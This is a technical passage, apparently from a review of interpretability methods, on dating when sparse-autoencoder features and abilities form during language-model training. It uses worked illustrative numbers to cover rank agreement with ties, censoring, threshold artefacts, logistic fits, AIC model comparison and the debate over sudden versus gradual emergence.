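Each onset is known only to fall between two checkpoints, so one feature definitely came before another only if its interval ends by the time the other's begins. Features born between the same two checkpoints are tied. A ranking of Pythia features will contain many ties because there are so few checkpoints from the period when Ge and colleagues found most features starting to form.

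If a researcher applies one rule to every feature at the same checkpoints, any two intervals either match exactly or don't overlap. Partial overlaps appear when the researcher widens an interval to cover several thresholds, or combines studies that used different checkpoints. Suppose feature A formed between steps 1,000 and 2,000, B between 1,000 and 8,000, and C between 4,000 and 8,000. A came before C, but B could have come first, second or last. Ranking the features by interval midpoint would put B second, which is only a guess. It is better to list only the pairs whose order is known.

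### Measuring how well two rankings agree

Kendall's tau-b compares two rankings pair by pair and allows for ties:

τ_b = (P − Q) / √( (n₀ − n₁)(n₀ − n₂) )

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. The total number of pairs is n₀, of which n₁ are tied in one ranking and n₂ in the other. The result is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for exactly reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones.

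Here are made-up birth steps for five features in two training runs:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words | 512 | 1,000 |
| Plural nouns | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Past-tense verbs | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Inside quotation marks | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Start of a loop | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Five features make ten pairs. Plural nouns and past-tense verbs are tied in run 1. The quotation and loop features are in opposite orders, and the other eight pairs agree:

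τ_b = (8 − 1) / √( (10 − 1)(10 − 0) ) = 0.74

Software that sorts tied features by their dictionary numbers would break the tie arbitrarily. The result would be 0.80 or 0.60, depending on which feature had the lower number.

Using fewer checkpoints also changes the result. With checkpoints only at steps 0, 1,000 and 16,000, three features in run 1 are dated to step 1,000 and two to step 16,000. In run 2, one is dated to step 1,000 and four to step 16,000. Tau-b falls to 0.41, although the networks are the same. Only two of the ten feature pairs now have a definite order in both runs, so a researcher should report that count beside tau-b.

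### Giving each feature a range of ranks

A single ranking doesn't show how easily noise could change it. To estimate this, a researcher can resample the measurement texts at random with replacement, recalculate the scores, apply the birth rule and rank the features again. After perhaps 1,000 repeats, the middle 95% of a feature's ranks gives its range. Each repeat should use the same texts for every feature, so that noise common to all the features doesn't distort the comparison.

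Suppose the plural feature in run 1 scores 0.21, 0.22 and 0.23 at steps 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, and then 0.40 from step 8,000 on. The threshold is 0.20, a birth requires three passes in a row, and resampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. The other four features rise so steeply that their birth dates never change.

| Birth of the plural feature | Share of resamples | Its rank |
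|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54% | 2.5 (tied with past-tense verbs) |
| 2,000 | 24% | 3 |
| 4,000 | 15% | 3.5 (tied with quotation marks) |
| 8,000 | 7% | 4.5 (tied with the start of a loop) |

The plural feature's 95% range runs from 2.5 to 4.5, so it could be anywhere from joint second to joint last. This range covers only noise from the text sample, not differences between SAE seeds.

Wilam gives a real example in which resampling showed that the order of two changes could not be determined. Wilam had predicted that two Python elements would stop sharing neurons only after the model got better at predicting the rarer one. Sharing fell by more than the noise for 11,402 of 14,196 pairs of elements. But when Wilam resampled the code patterns for 120 pairs, the interval for when the fall began covered a median of 30 of the 35 checkpoints. Wilam could therefore establish that sharing fell, but not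 whether it began to fall before or after prediction improved.

### Including features that never form

Dropping right-censored features, which don't reach the threshold within the record, can make a slow group look fast. Suppose a researcher follows ten features for single words and ten for abstract categories. All the word features form, but six of the category features don't form before the record ends. The other four form at steps 1,000, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000.

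| Share not yet formed by | Word features | Category features |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Step 2,000 | 70% | 70% |
| Step 4,000 | 40% | 60% |
| Step 8,000 | 20% | 60% |
| Step 16,000 | 0% | 60% |

Most of the categories never formed. Among features that did, the median birth is at step 4,000 for words and halfway between steps 1,000 and 2,000 for categories, which makes categories seem to form earlier. Each column of the table is a survival curve showing the share of features that have not yet formed. Stecher and colleagues used the same method to measure how long features last. The word curve falls below 50% by step 4,000, but the category curve never does, so the median birth for categories lies beyond the end of the record.

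When some features have a shorter record than others, the Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for the difference:

S(t) = product over checkpoints up to t of (1 − births / features still unborn and under observation)

Say ten features come from two runs, and two form at step 1,000. The shorter run then ends before four of its features have formed, which leaves four unborn features in the longer run. One of these forms at step 4,000. The estimated share still unborn is (1 − 2/10) × (1 − 1/4), or 60%. Dropping the shorter run's four unborn features would give 50%, and counting them as still unborn would give 70%. The estimate assumes that these lost features were as likely to form as those that remained.

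A researcher also needs a list of features that could have formed. An SAE alone can't provide one, since its dictionary contains only the features it found. The list has to come from labelled concepts, or from features found in other runs or larger models.

When ranking individual features, the simplest way to handle unborn ones is to tie them all for last place. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun et al., 2026) did this with 91 short tasks, such as copying a word or turning "run" into "running". It compared the order in which language models learned the tasks using Spearman's correlation, which correlates ranks. This is reasonable, but the shared last place can inflate agreement. Suppose two models each learn the same five of ten tasks, in random order, and never learn the other five. Their Spearman correlation would average 0.86, entirely because they fail the same tasks.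 Researchers should therefore also report the correlation for only the tasks that both models learned.

### How the threshold changes the order

A common threshold makes strong features look older. In this made-up example, each score is zero until the rise begins, climbs steadily and then stays level, and there is a checkpoint every 1,000 steps:

| Feature | Rise | Birth at 0.20 | Birth at half its maximum |
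|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | To 0.80, from step 1,000 to 9,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| Weak and slow | To 0.30, from step 1,000 to 9,000 | 7,000 | 5,000 |
| Weak and fast | To 0.30, from step 3,000 to 5,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The strong feature and the slow one start together and rise over the same period, but the common threshold dates them 4,000 steps apart. Using half of each feature's maximum as the threshold gives them the same birth time. It also moves the fast feature from second place to first, although that feature began to rise last. Neither threshold ranks the features in the order they started.

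Frequent features have the same advantage when the presence score is firing frequency, because rare features may never reach the minimum. Frequent features also have more examples, so their scores are less noisy and pass a noise-based threshold sooner. Measuring every feature on the same number of examples removes this second advantage.

The choice of threshold also matters in practice. Liu and colleagues found that models learned tasks in similar orders under fixed accuracy thresholds, but not under thresholds set as a fraction of each model's best score on each task. This may be because a relative threshold gives a date even to tasks a model never does well, which a fixed threshold would leave tied for last.

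### What predicts an early birth

The oldest detailed evidence concerns words rather than features. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained four networks and tracked how they learned 611 words that children typically learn early. At about 200 points in training, they measured each word's surprisal, −log₂ of the probability the network gave it, averaged over up to 512 occurrences. They counted a word as learned when a smooth curve fitted to its surprisal passed halfway between chance and the lowest value the network reached.

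The networks learned more frequent words first. The logarithm of a word's frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the networks learned it, compared with about 1% in children. The first words the networks learned included "a", "and" and "the", and the last included "giraffe" and "popsicle". Cut-offs from 10% to 90% gave the same direction of effect as the halfway point.

However, part of this effect comes from the score. One network's surprisal for "for" fell from 14.9 bits at chance to a minimum of 4.4, which puts the cut-off at 9.65 bits. A network that predicts from raw frequency alone has a surprisal of only 6.6 bits for a word that makes up 1% of the text. Chang and Bergen found that networks learned raw frequencies first, so a common word could count as learned before the network used any context. For a word that appears once in 100,000 tokens, raw frequency gives 16.6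 bits, which is worse than chance.

Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, raise the related objection that the surprisal score uses only places where the word belongs, so it doesn't test whether the network knows where the word doesn't belong. They tried nine measures, and some followed frequency much less closely than Chang and Bergen's. In the small models they trained, several measures, including Chang and Bergen's, changed too unsteadily for a threshold to be suitable. They instead dated a word to when its score became close to the scores at neighbouring points in training, which marks when the score settled rather than the word's birth.

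The evidence suggests that simple features form first. In *Sparse Features Through Time*, Inglis matched features between SAEs trained on different checkpoints of Pythia-70M and found that simpler features appeared earlier. This was an unreviewed four-week project for a 2024 course, but its conclusion fits with the work of Inaba and colleagues, whose SAEs captured knowledge about particular tokens before more abstract concepts.

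Two things could exaggerate this pattern. Some token features exist before training, so they necessarily come first. SAEs also tend to miss rare features, and a complex feature missed at an early checkpoint will get a late date. "Simple" also needs a definition, and Liu and colleagues note that research on this bias often leaves it vague. The number of different tokens that activate a feature would be one usable measure, provided the researcher chooses it before looking at the dates.

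Induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, allow a more direct test because researchers can change the training text and retrain. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* varied the frequency and reliability of repetition in the training text of 60 small models. Frequency is how often a token from earlier in the text came up again, and reliability is how often it was then followed by the same token as before. The heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 but not with the values swapped, although 9% of tokens completed a repeated pair in both cases. Reliability therefore seems to matter more than frequency.

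These properties predicted whether the heads formed and how strong they became. In a separate experiment on natural text, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started but did not significantly change when they started. The timing instead depended on the number of sequences per training step, B, and their length in tokens, C:

steps before the heads form ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

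Doubling the batch size B reduces the number of steps needed for the heads to form by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Within one run with a constant batch size, the order is the same whether measured in steps or tokens, but changing the unit can reverse a ranking of several runs.

The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the observed dates, over a range from about 500 to 2 million tokens per step. This is a strong fit, but the formula can still be wrong by enough to affect a ranking of features. For Pythia, with batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it predicts about step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, but Howe's induction score for Pythia was still close to zero at 1.07 billion tokens.

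Wilam's study of Python elements found a much weaker effect of frequency than Chang and Bergen did. The response to most elements shrank during training, and for 90 of the 169 it stopped shrinking before the end. An element ten times as frequent as another reached that point about 1.2 times earlier, measured in tokens. The neurons' responses had already formed by the first checkpoint, so this point does not date their birth. The estimated effect of frequency fell from 1.9 to 1.2 when Wilam stopped dividing the response by each neuron's ordinary variation, so more than half of the apparent effect came from the choice of score. Neither the sparsity of the response nor its depth in the network showed any ordering by frequency.

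### How well the order repeats

The order in which features form often repeats better than the dates. In Howe's 30 small transformers, the previous-token head always came before copying. Liu and colleagues compared models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters, and report Spearman correlations from 0.64 to 0.93 between pairs of models, with an average of 0.81. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then logic and basic world knowledge, with multistep arithmetic among the last. The paper gives these figures for 45 pairs, although the nine models it lists make only 36. Its checkpoints were about 20 billion tokens apart, so they cannot show the order of events within the period when most Pythia features form.

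*Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (Chang, Tu and Bergen, 2023) compared five training runs and found that prediction error on individual tokens often changed suddenly at similar points in each run. Frequent tokens varied less between runs, and the networks were less likely to forget them. A ranking may therefore be more repeatable for early, frequent features than for late, rare ones.

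Other results are much less regular. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They dated an ability to the first checkpoint at which the model's most likely next token was correct on a single prompt. The date at which models learned to continue a repeated sequence varied widely between seeds, and some of the smallest models never learned to do it. Larger models learned earlier on average, and all ten seeds succeeded at each of the two largest sizes.

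This seems to conflict with the induction-head study, which found no significant effect of model size and little variation across three seeds. But that study measured where a head attends, averaged over random sequences, while Baherwani and colleagues required one exact answer. A small change in the relative probabilities of two answers can make a wrong answer right, so the date when this happens is likely to be noisier.

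Baherwani and colleagues also trained networks on a task in which each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The networks learned the outputs one at a time, in an order that varied between seeds. Every output was equally frequent and needed the same number of inputs, so little favoured any particular order. Orders probably repeat across seeds when features differ substantially in frequency or difficulty, but not when they are similar. None of these studies ranked individual SAE features across seeds, so how well such a ranking would repeat is unknown.

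### Why coming first doesn't show causation

If one feature always forms before another, the network may need the first to build the second, or the first may just be more frequent or easier to learn. The order alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce the same order in every run.

The score alone can even make one feature appear to be born before another. Liu and colleagues found that models usually learned a combined task, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", after learning its parts, here adding "-ing" and capitalising. But if a model gets each part right 80% of the time, independently, it will get the combination right only 64% of the time. With a threshold of 80%, the parts would count as learned before the combination even if the model learned everything at the same rate.

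To test for a cause, a researcher has to stop the earlier feature from forming and see what happens to the later one:

1. Take a checkpoint from before either feature formed, make several copies and continue training them all on the same data.
2. In some copies, remove the earlier feature from the activations at every step. If d is its direction, scaled to length 1, each activation a becomes a − (a · d)d.
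3. In the control copies, remove an unrelated feature that is about as strong and as frequent.
4. Date the later feature in every copy, and treat it as censored wherever it doesn't form.

If the later feature is delayed or missing only in runs where the earlier one was blocked, the earlier one probably helps it form. A similar delay in the controls would suggest that the intervention damages training in general. If the later feature isn't delayed, either it doesn't need the earlier one or the network learned a substitute.

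The main practical difficulty is that directions rotate so much early in training that a fixed d would soon stop blocking anything. The researcher would need to find the direction again at short intervals and check with a new probe that the information is gone. Withholding the text from which the network learns the feature, as in Howe's networks trained without repetition, avoids this problem but may also remove text the network needs to learn the later feature.

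The opposite test supplies the earlier structure ahead of time. Baherwani and colleagues took attention patterns from the first Pythia checkpoint that could do a task and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing up to 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. This is good evidence that the earlier checkpoint lacked the right attention patterns, but it concerns behaviour at one checkpoint and doesn't show whether one feature leads to another.

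Their artificial task comes closer, because they intervened during training. They added a constant to the attention scores for the positions a network should attend to, and the network then learned the task almost at once, without the long plateaus seen in ordinary runs. A similar experiment could introduce a plural feature early in some copies of a model and measure when those copies learn verb agreement. This would test whether the feature speeds up what normally follows it.

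## Testing whether a birth was sudden or gradual

A birth date marks only one point on a feature's score curve, so two features with the same date can have risen at very different speeds, one within a few hundred steps and the other over a third of the training run. How steep a rise looks on a plot depends on the score, the axes and the checkpoints, though researchers often call a rise sudden because it looks steep. It is safer to measure how long the rise took and compare that with the gap between checkpoints and the length of the run.

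### Measuring the width of a rise

The logistic curve, an S-shape, is a convenient model of a rise:

s(t) = a + h / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

The score starts at a, climbs by h and reaches the midpoint of the climb at step t₀. The time constant τ sets the pace, and a larger τ means a slower rise. Solving for the step at which the score has completed a fraction q of its climb gives:

t(q) = t₀ + τ ln( q / (1 − q) )

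The score therefore passes 20% of the climb at t₀ − τ ln 4 and 80% at t₀ + τ ln 4, so the width of the rise is:

width = 2τ ln 4 ≈ 2.77τ

The same algebra gives the step at which the score crosses a threshold θ:

t(θ) = t₀ + τ ln( (θ − a) / (a + h − θ) )

Suppose a score climbs from 0.05 to 0.45. It reaches 0.20 at 0.51τ before the midpoint and 0.30 at 0.51τ after it. Here is what that means for a fast feature and a slow one:

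| | τ = 500 steps | τ = 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Width from 20% to 80% | about 1,390 steps | about 55,500 steps |
| Share of a 143,000-step Pythia run | 1% | 39% |
| Change in the birth date when θ moves from 0.20 to 0.30 | about 510 steps | about 20,400 steps |
| Checkpoints within the rise, if 1,000 steps apart | 1 or 2 | 55 or 56 |
| Checkpoints within the rise, if 10,000 steps apart | 0 or 1 | 5 or 6 |

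With checkpoints 10,000 steps apart, there is an 86% chance that none falls within the fast feature's rise. If none does, the score is below 20% of its climb at one checkpoint and above 80% at the next, so the plot shows a jump. The researcher can conclude only that the rise took less than 10,000 steps, which puts τ below about 3,600. A paper that reports the rise as sudden should also give this upper limit.

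In the unreviewed preprint *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to a language model's loss on individual tokens. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, the loss on a token typically stayed high, fell within a limited stretch of training and then levelled off. They use the logistic curve as a simple summary of noisy data and don't claim that learning follows it exactly. The same caution applies to features, because fitting a logistic curve returns a value of τ even for a score that drifts upwards throughout training.

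Another approach is to date the start of the rise. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, look for the step t at which improvement accelerates most:

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

Here f is the measured quantity and Δ is the comparison interval. If f follows a rising logistic curve and Δ is small, this expression peaks when f has completed about 21% of its rise, 1.3τ before the midpoint. That is about 660 steps early for the fast feature and 26,000 for the slow one.

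### Comparing a jump, a smooth rise and a staged rise

There seems to be no published procedure for deciding which of these shapes best describes a feature's onset, but standard statistical tools suit the problem. Take a made-up feature whose scores have a noise floor of 0.03, measured by repeating the analysis at fixed checkpoints:

| Step | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 | 80,000 |
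|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The researcher fits each shape to the scores and measures the remaining error in units of the noise:

χ² = Σ ( (score − fitted value) / 0.03 )²

A more flexible shape will usually fit better even if it is wrong, so the comparison needs a penalty for flexibility. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 for every number that the fit can adjust:

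AIC = χ² + 2 × (number of adjustable values)

| Shape | Adjustable values | χ² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump between two flat levels | 3 | 37.8 | 43.8 |
| Two jumps with a plateau between them | 5 | 8.2 | 18.2 |
| One logistic rise | 4 | 1.9 | 9.9 |

A lower AIC is better. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of less than 2 is no reason to prefer either shape, and a difference of more than 10 is strong evidence. The single jump is therefore ruled out. The smooth rise beats the two jumps by 8.3, which is fairly good evidence, although the plateau in the two-jump fit consists of a single checkpoint. A staged rise made of two logistic curves would have seven adjustable values, so its AIC would be at least 14 even if it fitted perfectly. The feature could still have risen in such stages, but nine checkpoints are too few to detect them.

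The best-fitting τ is about 6,000 steps, but values from roughly 3,000 to 9,500 raise χ² by less than 3.84, the usual limit for a 95% interval. The rise therefore took somewhere between 8,000 and 26,000 steps. This range is more informative than knowing which shape fits best.

Suppose the researcher had only the checkpoints at steps 10,000, 30,000, 50,000 and 70,000. A jump has an AIC of 11.4 and a logistic rise has 8.0, a difference of only 3.4. The logistic fit has as many adjustable values as there are scores, so it passes through all four points whatever the true shape of the rise. The scores show that most of the rise happened between steps 30,000 and 50,000, but only checkpoints from inside that interval could show whether it was sudden or gradual.

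The AIC is less reliable for shapes with an abrupt jump and for scores whose errors carry over from one checkpoint to the next. Instead of relying on the rule of thumb, a researcher can run a simulation, which involves taking the best-fitting jump, adding realistic noise based on the repeated measurements, fitting both shapes, and repeating this 1,000 times. If the logistic's AIC is lower than the jump's by 3.4 or more in a tenth of these artificial series, a gap of 3.4 in the real series is weak evidence of a gradual rise.

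### Scores that turn a slope into a jump

Any record with only two values, present and absent, has to jump when it changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes how a score can rise smoothly with the logarithm of model size while a test of whether the score exceeds a threshold jumps from 0 to 1. The threshold rules for dating a birth work the same way, so a birth date is never evidence that the birth was sudden. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a blog post, compares this effect to an athlete practising for a one-metre hurdle, whose jumps get steadily higher but whose chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

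Requiring several correct answers at once has a similar effect. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L tokens right with probability p^L. For ten tokens:

| Accuracy on each token | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.1% | 11% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| Average number wrong | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

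For a ten-token answer, raising accuracy per token from 80% to 95% raises the chance of a perfect answer from 11% to 60%, while the average number of errors falls by only 1.5. The size of the test also matters. At 50% accuracy per token, a model would get about one ten-token answer in a thousand completely right, so it would score zero on a 100-question test about 90% of the time.

This formula comes from a dispute about model size rather than training time. Researchers had reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly once language models reached a certain size. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the choice of score created most of these jumps. On arithmetic problems, the accuracy of GPT-3 models jumped with size, but the number of wrong digits in the same answers fell smoothly. With more test questions, even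 the smaller models scored above chance. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, later narrowed that conclusion by pointing out that jumps remained on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. It also questions the measure that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect emergence, which divides the total improvement by the median change between neighbouring model sizes. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total improvement is 85 points and the median change is 10, so the result is 8.5, which is below the cut-off for emergence despite the 70-point jump at the end.

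*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) is the most relevant reply for dating features because it used intermediate checkpoints. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, performance began to improve once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level. This turn appeared in accuracy and in two continuous scores, the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities), which is good evidence that all-or-nothing marking didn't create it. However, the turn only marks where the improvement began, and the improvement itself could have been gradual. The study also plots performance against loss, which falls quickly early in training and slowly later, so a rise that looks steep on that axis could take many steps.

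*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) finds that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly together during training. The preprint interprets this as a real reorganisation of the model. Agreement between measures is stronger evidence than a jump in one score, but these measures may not be independent. A model that starts to produce more real words could change its average word length and its vocabulary at the same time.

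An all-or-nothing score is still the right choice when only a complete answer is useful. Windows on Theory notes that one wrong step can make a chain of reasoning fail, so the jump in success may be what a user would notice. But that score measures performance on the task, and a researcher who wants to know how a feature formed needs a continuous score for the feature itself, such as its decoder norm or the signed effect of removing it.

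### Time axes and averages

Changing the time axis can make a rise look faster or slower without changing any score. The fast feature, with τ at 500 and its midpoint at step 2,000, passes 20% at about step 1,310 and 80% at about step 2,690. The slow feature, with τ at 20,000 and its midpoint at step 80,000, passes 20% at about step 52,300 and 80% at about step 107,700. The slow rise is 40 times as wide on a linear axis, but the two curves have exactly the same shape on a logarithmic axis because each feature reaches 80% at 2.06 times the step where it passed 20%.

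Both axes are valid, since a linear axis shows differences in steps and a logarithmic axis shows ratios. A logarithmic axis is useful when the spacing between checkpoints doubles, but it compresses late changes and makes them look sudden. The simplest solution is to report both the difference and the ratio, here 1,390 steps and a factor of 2.06.

Averaging creates the opposite error by making sudden jumps look gradual. Suppose a feature's score jumps from 0 to 1 in each of five training runs, at steps 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000. The average score rises by 0.2 at each of these steps, so it seems to climb steadily over 8,000 steps, although no individual run did. When every curve is an abrupt jump of the same height, the average shows the share of runs or features that have already jumped, and the length of its rise reflects how much their dates differ.

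Wang and colleagues found this pattern on a large scale. A model's overall loss falls smoothly, but they closely reproduced its rate of decline by adding up the brief drops on individual tokens. The rate depended mostly on how many tokens the model was learning at each point. To compare the drops, they centred each one at zero, sorted them into 40 groups by learning time, and averaged the drops within each group. The drops had similar shapes in all the groups.

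Aligning curves before averaging them would also work for features, but it can create false jumps. If a researcher aligns series of pure noise at their largest increases, the average will rise sharply at the alignment point. The researcher should therefore run the same alignment on features known to be absent.

Even the loss on a single example can be an average of several changes. Kangaslahti and colleagues trained a small network to add three-digit numbers and grouped examples by the shape of their loss curves. The groups matched the position of the digit being predicted. When they split the changes in loss by the direction in which the network's weights were moving, they also found groups for carrying a digit, which had not been visible in the ordinary loss curves. A feature's presence score can also average several changes. The formation score of Xu and colleagues, for instance, averages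 over 300 pairs of examples, so its curve could be smooth even if pairs became similar abruptly at different times.

Sparse checkpoints can also make separate changes look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) found that a BERT language model's use of short and long stretches of context seemed to improve simultaneously. In a modified training run, the improvements came one after another. The paper notes that the ordinary run may only have looked different because its change came later, when checkpoints were further apart.

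Comparing seeds at one checkpoint can test for abrupt change without averaging. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small networks on addition. At some model sizes, most networks either succeeded or failed, with few in between, and the two clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error. As the models got larger, the average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

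That study varied model size, but the same idea applies to training time. Suppose a feature's birth dates across many seeds are spread evenly over 10,000 steps. At a checkpoint in the middle of that period, about 14% of the networks will be partway through the rise if each rise takes 1,390 steps, and about half will be if each takes 5,000. The share of intermediate scores therefore gives a rough estimate of the width of the rise, even with no other checkpoint nearby.

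### How a slow cause can have a sudden effect

Even after these artefacts are ruled out, a feature's score may rise quickly although its cause has been acting for a long time. A logistic curve, for example, describes something that grows in proportion to its current size at first, then slows as it nears a limit. With τ at 500, growing from 0.01% to 5% of the final strength takes about 3,100 steps, and noise could hide all of that growth. The visible rise from 20% to 80% takes about 1,390 steps. Windows on Theory describes a similar result from its author's research, in which a network's error dropped abruptly although the weights on the relevant inputs had been growing gradually.

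Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, a single-author preprint without peer review, offers a theory of this delay. Yang attaches a probe to the network that tries to sort its activations into clusters but has no effect on the network's training. Each cluster has a centre, and they all share a precision, β, which is one divided by the variance within a cluster. A higher precision means tighter clusters. The analysis starts with all the centres at the average activation, so the probe has not yet separated anything. This arrangement becomes unstable when β exceeds a critical precision:

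β_c = 1 / λ_max

λ_max is the variance of the activations along the direction in which they vary most. If that variance is 4, the critical precision is 0.25. Below it, the probe pulls centres back together after a small disturbance. Above it, the centres move apart, because separate clusters now fit the activations better. As training spreads the activations out, λ_max grows and β_c falls.

Near the critical point, the separation between the centres, ε, follows the pitchfork equation:

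dε/dt = (β − β_c)ε − αε³ + noise

The name comes from the graph of its solutions, in which a single stable value (ε = 0) splits into two stable branches once β passes β_c. The first term makes a small separation grow exponentially, and the cubic term eventually stops the growth. If β − β_c stays constant and there is no noise, ε² follows a logistic curve with a time constant of 1 / (2(β − β_c)).

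Suppose β − β_c and α are both 0.001 per step and the initial separation is 0.001. The time constant is then 500 steps, and ε² eventually reaches 1. ε² takes about 6,200 steps to reach 0.20, but only another 1,390 to reach 0.80. A researcher with a threshold of 0.20 would date the birth to step 6,200, although the instability had been there from the start and nothing in the equation changed then.

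Yang reports a much longer delay in grokking, the late jump in test accuracy described earlier. In small transformers learning addition modulo 97, β passed β_c at about step 37, but the clusters and the jump in test accuracy didn't appear until about step 8,900. The delay depended on weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the weights:

| Weight decay | Average step of the jump in test accuracy |
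|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8,900 |
| 0.5 | 22,433 |
| 0.3 | 38,150 |
| 0.1 | 147,167 |
| 0 | None within 50,000 steps |

The crossing came at step 36 or 37 whether weight decay was 1.0, 0.3 or 0, so it can't predict by itself whether a network will go on to learn the task. The network without weight decay ended with β further above β_c than any other, so the simple pitchfork equation doesn't explain the delay either, and Yang has to add a term for weight decay. The date of the crossing may also depend as much on the probe as on the network. Yang chose β's low starting value and how fast β could rise, so β might well cross at a different step with a different probe.

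Yang compared two formulas for the delay using an AIC like the one above. A power law, with the delay proportional to weight decay to the power of −1.23, beat an exponential by 19.3. This is strong evidence that the power law fits better than the exponential, but it doesn't show that the power law is accurate. Yang says it is within about 10% at every setting, but the predictions in the preprint are 26% too low at a weight decay of 0.2 and 16% too low at 0.7. These errors are within the variation between seeds, so the power law is a reasonable summary.

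No one has yet used the theory to date a feature's birth in a language model. In the middle layer of Pythia-160M that Yang examined, the activations vary about 380 times as much along their main direction as they do on average across all directions, so the probe starts above the critical precision and no crossing is visible. Yang instead followed an SAE as it trained on activations from the finished model. The transition at step 261 of 20,000 occurred during the SAE's training, while Pythia's weights stayed fixed.

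The "feature lottery" of the title comes from this experiment. At step 1,000, Yang ranked the SAE's entries by purity, meaning how consistently the words that activated an entry most strongly belonged to one part of speech. By the end of training, the top tenth had an average purity of 0.82, compared with 0.47 for the bottom tenth and 0.22 for words chosen at random. Purity at step 1,000 therefore helps predict which entries will be easy to interpret.

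The experiment also exposed a problem with Hungarian matching. At step 46, comparing each entry with its own later version gave a correlation in purity of about 0.03, as expected before the entries had specialized. Matching entries by their firing patterns gave about 0.30, because it paired pure entries with other pure entries and made them look as though they had persisted. A researcher who uses matched entries to argue that a feature developed gradually should check for this effect.

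### Learning in plateaus and drops

In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (ICLR 2026), Zhang, Saxe and Latham explain why a network might learn in several stages. A saddle is a setting of the weights where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions, as at a mountain pass. Training slows near a saddle, which produces a plateau in the loss. Once the weights move far enough along a downward direction, the loss drops quickly until the weights approach the next saddle.

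The saddles come from the solutions of smaller networks. A network with three hidden units can copy the best solution of a network with two, for example by leaving the extra unit at zero. This copy is often a saddle for the larger network, which can improve only by using the extra unit. Each stage therefore tends to add one or a few effective units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, depending on the network.

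The stages are separate only if some parts of the network grow much faster than others. In a two-layer linear network with small starting weights, the growth rate depends on how strongly each input pattern is related to the output. If two patterns start at 0.001 and grow exponentially at rates of 2 and 1, the faster one reaches 1 after 3.45 units of time, when the slower one is still at 0.03. Both grow from the beginning, but their effects appear one after the other.

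In simplified attention layers, the differences come from the random starting weights. A basic version of the growth equation is dv/dt = v², where v is the weight, so a larger weight grows disproportionately faster. If two weights start at 0.010 and 0.005, the first reaches 1 at time 99, when the second is still just under 0.01, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to about 100.

Zhang and colleagues confirmed predictions of the theory in simulations. Adding attention heads shortened the plateaus because it brought the largest starting weights closer together. Adding units to a linear network had little effect. Making all the patterns equally strong removed the later plateaus from the linear network but only shortened those in attention layers. Larger random starting weights also shortened the plateaus, and networks that start with very large weights generally learn without distinct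 stages.

This is a reason to include a staged rise among the shapes to compare. A researcher can test the explanation in a small model by retraining it with larger starting weights, which should shorten the plateaus if saddles cause them. The theory is less informative about large language models, because its analysis of how training proceeds covers only two-layer networks, though many deeper networks in the simulations also learned in stages. The theory also concerns the network's loss and weights, so a plateau in the loss doesn't show that any particular SAE feature stopped growing.

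## What studies have found about sudden and gradual emergence

Researchers have reported both sudden and gradual emergence, sometimes in the same family of models, but they have measured different things. Some follow single features, some follow circuits (the groups of attention heads and neurons that carry out a task), and others follow only the model's performance. They also use different checkpoints and onset rules, which can be enough to change whether emergence looks sudden or gradual.

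### Pythia features that start together

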